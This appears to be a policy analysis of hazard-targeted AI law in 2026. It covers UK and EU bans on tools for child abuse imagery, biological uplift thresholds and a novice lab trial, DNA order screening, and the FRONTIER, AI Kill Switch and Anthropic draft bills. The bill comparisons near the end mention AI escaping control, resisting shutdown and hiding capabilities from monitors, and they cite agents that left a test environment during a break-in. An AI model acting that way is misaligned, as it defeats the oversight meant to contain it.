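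The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a downloaded model, a file that modifies one, or a website. The images include photographs, realistic fakes and some drawings.

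The maximum penalty is five years in prison. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), the offence applies to companies as well as individuals, and a director who consents to a company's offence is also guilty. The offence has no compute threshold or revenue test, so the same rule applies to a teenager with a laptop and a large technology company. Scotland and Northern Ireland have near-identical offences.

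Someone who received a tool without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. So does someone who neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the tool was. The accused has to prove either defence. The operator of a website that stores users' files commits no offence if it did not know that a file was such a tool and promptly removed it on finding out. This spares an operator hosting thousands of models from inspecting each one, but the offence also gives it little reason to look for such tools.

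The offence starts only when the government sets a date by regulation, and on 25 August 2026 the official copy of the Act still marked it as not in force. Making or possessing the images was already illegal, so until the offence starts, the gap in the law concerns people who hold or sell a tool but have no images.

### Purpose and ability

The words "made or adapted for use" refer to the tool's purpose. Someone who takes an ordinary image model and retrains it to produce abuse images has adapted it for that use, and anyone who knowingly keeps a copy commits the possession offence. The company that made the original model probably has not committed an offence, even if a determined user could produce the same images with it.

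Parliament changed the wording late in the bill's passage. The final version makes it a crime to adapt "a thing", which need not already be an illegal tool when the person starts adapting it. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible, described this and related amendments as minor drafting changes, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The change matters for AI because adapting a general model is much cheaper than building a new one.

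The Act does not say whether making abuse images must be a tool's only purpose or its main one. If a company sold an image generator with no filters and advertised that it would draw anything, a prosecutor could argue that the company made it partly for illegal images, while the company could reply that it made a general tool for adults. A court would have to infer the purpose from evidence such as the training data, the advertisements and how the developer responded to complaints.

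Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the offence does little about careless developers with a legitimate purpose. In early 2026, for example, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, investigated a platform after people used its AI chatbot to create sexualised images, including child abuse material. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) explains that Ofcom could act because the chatbot was part of a social media platform. A standalone chatbot might have been outside the Online Safety Act. In February the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to chatbot providers. A general chatbot is hard to describe as a tool made for abuse images, so the complaint against its provider has to be that its safeguards were missing or too weak.

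### A softer rule for images of adults

The same Act has a second offence, for tools that make fake intimate images, which people often call "nudification" apps. It differs from the first in several ways:

| | Tools for child abuse images | Tools for fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering | Making, adapting, supplying, offering |
| Test | Someone made or adapted the tool for that use | A reasonable person would think the accused made or supplied it for that use |
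| Defence based on safeguards | None | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| Maximum prison term | 5 years | 3 years |
| Status on 25 August 2026 | Not in force | In force since 29 June 2026 |

The reasonable-person test in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it harder for the seller of a nudification app to escape liability by calling it a fashion tool. That label gives the seller little protection if the app's examples and customer reviews are all about undressing classmates.

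The Act provides the defence because adults can consent. An artist may want a tool that makes nude pictures of a consenting adult, and the picture alone does not show whether that person agreed. The defence therefore depends on what the tool's maker did to prevent abuse. Children cannot consent to such images, so the first offence needs no such defence. Someone who adapts an AI model to make child abuse images cannot avoid conviction by adding an age check.

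### The EU ban

The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, extends Article 5's bans to AI for making child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. It covers systems whose purpose is to create such material and systems that reach the market without reasonable measures to prevent it. It also prohibits businesses from using AI systems to make such material.

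The EU deals with general models through the part of its ban about missing safeguards. A company can keep selling an image generator for advertising and illustration if it takes reasonable precautions, even though the underlying model may be able to produce illegal images. If it takes no precautions, it breaks the law, even if it never intended anyone to make such images. The UK's offence for child abuse images covers a company that takes no precautions only if a court finds that it made the tool for that use.

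The EU rule covers fewer people than the UK offence. The AI Act does not impose its duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons, so a man who makes abuse images at home falls under national criminal law. The UK offence covers him as soon as he possesses the tool. The EU punishes companies with fines. For a large company, the fine for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

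"Reasonable" is a flexible standard, which lets the rule adapt as the technology changes but makes it harder to know in advance what complies. If users try a million times a year to get illegal images from a service and its filter stops 99.9 percent of those attempts, 1,000 still succeed. Whether that is reasonable may depend on what better filters would cost and how quickly the company deals with the failures. Developers of open-weight models have a harder task because users can switch off a filter that sits outside the model. A lasting precaution has to be built into the model itself, for example by carefully selecting its training data.

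### Testing when the test is a crime

A developer cannot know whether its precautions work without trying to defeat them. This is legal for most dangerous capabilities. For example, a tester can ask a model to break into a practice network that the tester owns. But when a tester defeats the precautions against child sexual abuse images, the model produces an illegal image, which the tester then possesses.

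Consider a safeguard that fails once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 20 attempts has only about a 2 percent chance of seeing a failure. After 3,000 attempts the chance is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95,

or 95 percent, but by then the tester should expect to have made about three illegal images. A test thorough enough to be useful is therefore almost certain to involve a crime.

The UK government acknowledged in a press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, that criminal liability had kept developers from testing their models. Hanson (2025) added in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers who cannot test cannot identify when safeguards fail. The ban on tools makes the problem worse for investigators, who may need to keep a copy of an illegal generator to learn how it works.

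Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State create defences for people the government has authorised to test technology. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge a fee for it and withdraw it, and regulations can make it a crime to break the conditions. The defences can cover both the tools and the images, and related offences such as possessing written advice on abusing children, so testers can examine chatbots as well as image models.

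The section describes two kinds of test. The first is whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create illegal material. The second, a capability evaluation, is whether people could use the technology that way, and it applies to general models that the offence does not cover.

This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers are not protected until regulations create the defence and they receive an authorisation. The separate defence for preventing or investigating crime is less certain, because a developer would have to persuade a court after being charged. The Act does not require anyone to test, so a developer that would rather not know what its model can do may never apply, and a small one may be put off by the fee and conditions. A law that requires reasonable safeguards gives developers a stronger reason to test, so the EU's rule and the UK's testing power would work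 better together than alone. EU developers may face the same obstacle as British ones if their national law makes it a crime to create the images even for a test.

### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, or to threaten to do so, but it does not ban the tools used to make them. It covers real images and realistic AI-made ones, with different conditions for adults and children. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces this removal requirement. Older federal laws already prohibited making and possessing child sexual abuse images.

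A rule about published images avoids the question of what a tool is for. It applies whether the image came from a nudification app, a general model or a photo editor, and it places no new duties on developers of general models. But it applies only once someone has published the image or threatened to. Under the removal duty, the victim has to find the image and report it, and by then other people may have saved copies. The duty also does not cover images that classmates share by email. A platform with 48 hours to decide may delete lawful pictures to be safe, and the Act protects it from liability if it does so in good faith.

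Under codes that Ofcom put forward in November 2026, pornography sites must use "hash matching", which compares uploads with a database of known illegal material, according to *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from the UK's culture department (DCMS). This works well for old photographs that people keep sharing, but it can't detect a new AI-made image until somebody has found and recorded it, and a generator can produce images faster than analysts can record them. That is a good reason to act against the tools as well. The UK's Act does so, and it also gives platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images.

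### Why a ban suits this hazard

The public loses almost nothing from a total ban on tools for making child sexual abuse images, because only testers and investigators have a legitimate need for them, and the law can exempt both. A court can usually recognise the output by looking at it. It does not have to estimate how much the tool helped, as it would with a model that gives advice about an attack, because the user does not need to complete several more steps before harm occurs. This is why legislators could write the rule without a performance threshold.

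The rule for images of adults is less simple, because a picture doesn't show whether the person consented. Tools for finding software flaws are even harder to regulate, because defenders need them too. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 therefore makes it an offence to make or adapt a hacking tool intending that someone will use it for a crime, or to supply one believing that this is likely, rather than banning the tools themselves. A company that sells a general model to a million programmers does not intend a crime, but it can be almost certain that a few of its customers do.

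## Biological weapons: testing models and screening DNA orders

Unlike an image model, which can produce an illegal picture by itself, a chatbot cannot produce a virus. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a model still needs a laboratory, practical skill and materials, and may have to buy some of them from a specialist company. Lawmakers can therefore control the hazard at two points, by regulating the model that might give the advice or the companies that sell the materials.

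### Biological thresholds in company policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels for biological and chemical capability as well as for hacking. A model is "High" if it meaningfully helps people with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Because the 2021 baseline is fixed, small improvements from one model to the next add up. Each could look harmless if OpenAI compared new models only with those already on sale.

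Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons and more capable attackers. Anthropic reworded it in version 3.3 of its policy, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The threshold previously described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now describes a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model could help a moderately resourced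 team a great deal without replacing a leading specialist.

These thresholds apply to models, so one company can have models on both sides of them. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. It later treated Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the same protections as the larger Claude Opus 5. A law triggered by a developer's revenue would treat both Sonnet models alike.

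### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

The developer decides how to classify its own model. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. This meant adding the CB-1 safeguards without first showing that anyone could build a weapon with the model. Anthropic thus avoided the problem OSHA had with benzene, when the Supreme Court struck down the agency's exposure limit because it had not first shown a significant risk.

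A model below the CB-2 threshold can still be dangerous. In June Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below it, but *Claude Fable 5*, the safety report published with the model, calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The report also says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic made this judgment itself, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra.

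Outsiders have examined some of these decisions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* looks at Anthropic's finding that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was also below CB-2. The review used public evidence and raises, among other issues, how much the assessment depends on labor-intensive evaluations. A reviewer with only public evidence can check whether the conclusion follows from the published results but can't repeat the tests. Developers also have good reason to withhold some results, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help an attacker. Independent confirmation would therefore require an evaluator with access to the model and permission to see the sensitive results.

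### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds both depend on uplift for people with little training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this uplift.

The researchers recruited 153 people who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and divided them at random into two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet but not AI, while the 77 in the second could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals, equipment and safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The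 people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed it, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). With so few successes, this is weak evidence about whether AI helped. Two more in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8 percent and put it ahead. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, also notes that one or two lucky participants could have swayed the comparison.

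When the five tasks are considered separately, the AI group did better on four. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, though chance could explain that gap. Hong and colleagues also combined the results in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

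People with AI tended to get further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and that lead could matter for an attacker who had more than eight weeks.

### What the trial says about newer models

These results are much less alarming than the models' test scores. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core sequence, about five times the actual share.

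One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, in which case better models might not change much. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later analysed participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes could therefore give more help to users with the same laboratory skills.

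The trial can't show how much more. Its newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received only partway through, and Anthropic has since released several models that it considers much more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They note that participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most beginners competent virologists in two months, but it doesn't establish whether the models of 2026 are dangerous.

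### Uplift as a legal trigger

A law could require safeguards for any model that a trial had shown to double a novice's chance of success. This trigger would measure the hazard more directly than any other trigger for AI, but it would be very slow to use. In one trial, almost eight months passed between the first laboratory session and publication of the results. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, and people had been using the tested models throughout.

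A reliable answer would also take many more people. Suppose success without AI is 6.6 percent, as in the trial, and a regulator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a model that doubles it to 13.2 percent. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the standard formula gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 317

people in each group, or about 630 in total. Participants in the 2025 trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions. At the same rate, 630 people would spend about 93,000 hours in the laboratory to test one generation of models. A small developer could not pay for that, and a large one would have released a successor before the trial ended.

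Easier tasks would let trials use fewer people, because more participants would succeed, but they would also be less like making a weapon. Trials may be more useful for checking cheaper tests than for triggering regulation. If models that score highly on a written test keep failing to help beginners in the laboratory, regulators will know that the test exaggerates the danger and can raise the score that triggers regulation. Until they have that evidence, lawmakers have to choose whether to err toward too much caution or too little. Anthropic errs toward caution by adding safeguards to a model it only suspects of having CB-1 capabilities, which burdens the public little as long as the safeguards block only a narrow range of requests.

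### A lower compute threshold for biological models

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, tried a quicker method by setting a lower compute threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These models work with the letters of DNA or proteins, much as a chatbot works with words, and some can design new sequences. Developers of models above the threshold had to report to the government on their training, security and safety tests.

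About ten of the older Nvidia chips in the earlier example could reach this threshold in a year, while the general threshold of 10^26 would take about 10,000. A university department could afford ten, so the order could apply to small laboratories that California's SB 53 does not cover.

The kind of training data is more closely related to the hazard than a company's revenue is, but it's still a proxy. Many biological models help scientists design medicines or industrial enzymes, and the order would have covered a large model of this kind even if it was no use for work on viruses. That error is tolerable because filing a report is a fairly small burden.

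The order was more likely to miss a dangerous model. A general chatbot trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, mostly on ordinary text, fell below the general threshold however much biology it had learned. Developers could also have exploited the word "mainly". A developer who had used 4 × 10^23 operations on biological data could have raised the model's threshold a thousandfold by adding enough other text to make that data a minority. A legislature that revived the idea could prevent this by counting only the computation spent on biological data.

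### How suppliers screen DNA orders

The same executive order also led to a 2024 framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. Researchers send a supplier the sequence they want, and the supplier makes the DNA and posts it to them. Some laboratories can make DNA on site with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser.

Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes how suppliers screen orders in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Companies like his check who their customers are and compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. The hazard triggers this review, but the outcome depends on the user, because a vaccine laboratory may have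 a good reason to buy a sequence that would be alarming in an order from a private house.

Suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. In 2002 scientists made a known virus chemically, and private organisations began looking for ways to prevent misuse (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Many suppliers now follow a shared protocol written by an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Gammack calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a rival that skips it may win the sale.

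### The November 2026 policy

The 2024 framework made screening a condition of US government funding for life sciences research (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. They issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the policy's main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up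 DNA. It must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an attacker. Benchtop synthesisers must refuse any job that the software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

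The screening targets the hazard, but the duty to use it depends on who funds the research. Federal funding is a poor proxy for danger, since the rule covers a federally funded university botanist who orders harmless plant genes but not a company or amateur without federal funding who places a dangerous order. The burden on the botanist is small because her supplier handles most of the screening. Officials probably chose this trigger because they can attach conditions to federal grants without a new law. Some suppliers may screen all customers because running one system is simpler, but nothing requires them to.

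王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, relays experts' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules for machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in laboratories.

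The UK issued voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers and their customers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must adopt before the duties apply. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply.

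### What the bills in Congress would change

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January as S. 3741, would put the duty on suppliers:

| | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Receiving federal money for life sciences research | Selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to anyone in the US |
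| Main duty | Buy only from certified suppliers | Screen orders and customers |
| Penalty | Loss of funding, for up to five years | Up to $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for an organisation |
| How it can change | A later administration can rewrite it | Only Congress could repeal it, but officials would update the details at least every two years |

This trigger is much closer to the hazard because it covers every US sale, regardless of who pays. The bill would also let suppliers compare suspicious orders without revealing their customers' secrets, so that someone could not hide a dangerous order by splitting it among several companies. It limits the burden by exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks and allowing quicker reviews for universities and other institutions with a good record. Independent researchers and new firms would face slower reviews, as with vetting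 for AI models.

NTI wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with H.R. 10197, a House bill that, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), lawmakers introduced in August and sent to committee. It would also extend screening to foreign customers, whom S. 3741 leaves out. Neither bill is likely to pass in its present form, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Another House bill, H.R. 3029, would support voluntary standards instead, according to the House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. Standards would help willing suppliers screen better, but they wouldn't solve Gammack's problem of rivals who skip screening to win sales.

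In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA in signing an open letter that asked Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA companies that already screen would benefit because their competitors would bear the same cost, and AI companies would get a safeguard that another industry pays for.

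### Registration under the Select Agent rules

US law is stricter with people who already hold a dangerous organism than with people who order DNA that could be used to make one. The Select Agent rules, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run, list several dozen organisms and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer one must register, secure the site and submit to inspections. The FBI checks each person who will have access. Small amounts of some toxins are exempt, much as chemical regulations exempt quantities below a threshold.

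Congress built these rules up in stages. In 1995 a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail after misrepresenting himself to the supplier, and the following year Congress passed a law regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress barred certain people from access to these pathogens and required laboratories to register any they already had.

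The rules apply to anyone who possesses a listed hazard, whether a large company or a single scientist. They then screen people partly by group. For example, they bar people with serious criminal convictions, as well as foreign nationals from countries that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism, unless those nationals are permanent residents. Like the June order on Anthropic's models, this last restriction is based on nationality, but it excludes citizens of a few countries rather than every foreigner, and it applies to a small number of laboratories that can check passports.

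People who pass the registration checks can still be dangerous. The FBI concluded that the sender of the anthrax letters was a scientist at a US Army laboratory who worked with the bacteria as part of his job, though he died before the evidence could be tested at trial. The list also can't include an organism that nobody has made yet.

An AI law could borrow the registration part more easily than the list. It could require everyone who holds the unprotected version of a model with CB-1 capabilities to register, secure it and record who has access. This would work for a model that exists on a few guarded servers but not for an open-weight model with a million copies, because a file on a laptop is common and raises no suspicion, unlike a freezer of bacteria in a private garage.

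### Whether the AI developer still matters

A DNA supplier that screens orders refuses a dangerous one whether the customer got the idea from Anthropic's model, a Chinese open-weight model or a textbook. Screening rules therefore also guard against misuse of models from developers that state AI laws miss, including small AI laboratories and foreign companies. They also leave the public free to ask a chatbot about virology.

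Rules for suppliers still need nearly complete coverage, as rules for models do. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, give the aims of Sentinel Bio, an organisation that funds work on DNA screening. By 2030 it wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen and each of them catches a dangerous order nine times in ten. A buyer who picks a supplier at random has a

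0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent

chance of being caught. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen has no chance of being caught. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. The November policy may work against this, because federally funded scientists have to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone else who learns this can work out which are not. Covering every supplier, as S. 3741 would for US sales, removes most of the problem.

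Gaps in supplier rules are also easier to close later. A company that starts screening orders next year protects the public from then on, even if it filled every order before that. A developer that has released a dangerous model's weights can't add comparable protection afterward.

AI may weaken the screening of DNA orders. Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks different but does the same thing. Monrad and colleagues think AI agents may already make many current screening methods inadequate unless someone improves them. They are funding better software, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust. DNA suppliers therefore depend partly on what AI developers allow their models to do, and a rule about biological design capabilities would protect the screening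 system as well as the public.

Gronvall stresses that people can obtain a dangerous organism without ordering synthetic DNA. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on some of these other routes, including contract laboratories, which do experiments for paying customers, and suppliers of live pathogens. Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural outbreaks too. None of these measures has a close equivalent for cyberattacks, because a person with a capable hacking model needs only a computer and an internet connection, with no specialist supplier who could refuse an order.

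## The federal bills of 2026 and a draft hazard-targeted rule

A DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order, but a cyberattack planned with an AI model doesn't depend on a supplier who could do the same. A law against AI-assisted hacking therefore has to regulate the model or whoever holds it. Three federal proposals from 2026 would give the government a way to stop a dangerous model: the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and a draft bill by Anthropic. Under all three, whether a company is covered depends on computing power and money.

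### Which companies the bills would cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four colleagues. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the three state laws use. (The bill misprints this number as 10 times 26, but Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms it.) The developer's duties then depend on its revenue and spending over the past three years:

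| Tier | Revenue and spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a licensed outside organisation judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

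A start-up that spends $1.5 billion a year but has annual revenue of $10 million falls outside the large tier, because its revenue over three years is only $30 million. A supermarket chain that trains one frontier model for $150 million also falls outside it, although the state laws would treat the chain as a large developer.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day. The bill covers companies that offer others access to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous calendar year. Unlike the state laws, the bill can cover a company that only runs other developers' models. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions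 every year and would have to consider what the systems can do.

Anthropic has shared its bill privately with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the main terms. The bill builds on a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework covers developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The start-up in the example above would be covered because of its spending. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

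### Size or capability in the FRONTIER Act

Press accounts disagree about what determines a company's duties under the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, wrote that the bill would base those duties on what a system can do. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* tied the bill's audits and assessments to a company's revenue and resources.

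WLRN is right. Computing power, revenue and spending determine a developer's tier, and test results cannot change it. A company in the large tier does not need the licensed outside assessment even if its model is more dangerous than any from the very large tier. The sponsors also describe the bill this way in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, which refers to requirements "based on the size of a frontier AI developer". An earlier draft from June used a simpler size test, annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

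Capability does affect what large developers must do. In their frameworks, they must set thresholds for deciding whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and they must compare each frontier model with those thresholds before deciding whether to release it. Each company chooses its own thresholds, as under the state laws, though a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

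The Under Secretary would also adjust the thresholds for coverage, aiming to include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. However, the bill allows only increases. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would then take

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

operations in 2029. It would be just as dangerous, but the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

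### When the government could stop a model

The bills name similar hazards but give the government different powers:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Help with weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; escape from control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from control | Resistance to shutdown; hidden capabilities or actions; loss of control; other unintended harm |
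| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, for unintended harm only |
| When the government can act | The risk is present or impending | The risk is foreseeable and near-term | An incident has already occurred |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Homeland Security |

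The June framework included a fourth hazard, AI that speeds up AI development, according to Quartz (2026). That hazard is not on Baker Botts' list of the dangers that could justify halting a model under the draft bill.

Suppose outside assessors discover that a very large developer's public model can disable most power companies' control systems, but nobody has used it to do so yet. Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessors must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model immediately for up to 45 days. Anthropic's draft has the same 72-hour deadline, but the Commerce Department must then persuade a judge to act. No incident has occurred, so under the AI Kill Switch Act the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only if the model had hidden its ability from a monitoring system.

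The sponsors' publicity makes the AI Kill Switch Act sound broader than it is. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". But the bill's emergency power requires a finding that an incident "has occurred", and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Asianet Newsable reported that the sponsors cited the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered that break-in because it happened during a test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

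The FRONTIER Act deals with loss of control over a frontier model better than California's SB 53 does. Developers would have to report any such incident within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt.

The FRONTIER Act would also have made it harder for Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, to justify the June order on Anthropic's models as a response to an imminent catastrophe. He would have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing at which he had to support the order with evidence. But the Secretary has 30 days to hold a hearing and decide, and the June order lasted only 18 days, so it could have ended before he decided. An order under the bill could also restrict "categories of persons", so Lutnick could have excluded foreign nationals again. Because the bill limits only actions based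 on imminent catastrophic risk, he might still have used export rules by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

### Anthropic's interest in its own bill

Anthropic is among the largest AI developers, so its own bill would regulate it. The company knows better than most legislators which tests and safeguards are workable, but it also has an interest in rules it can easily meet. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would also stop every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and the department would have to go to court to do so. That would protect Anthropic from another shutdown ordered by letter, like the one in June.

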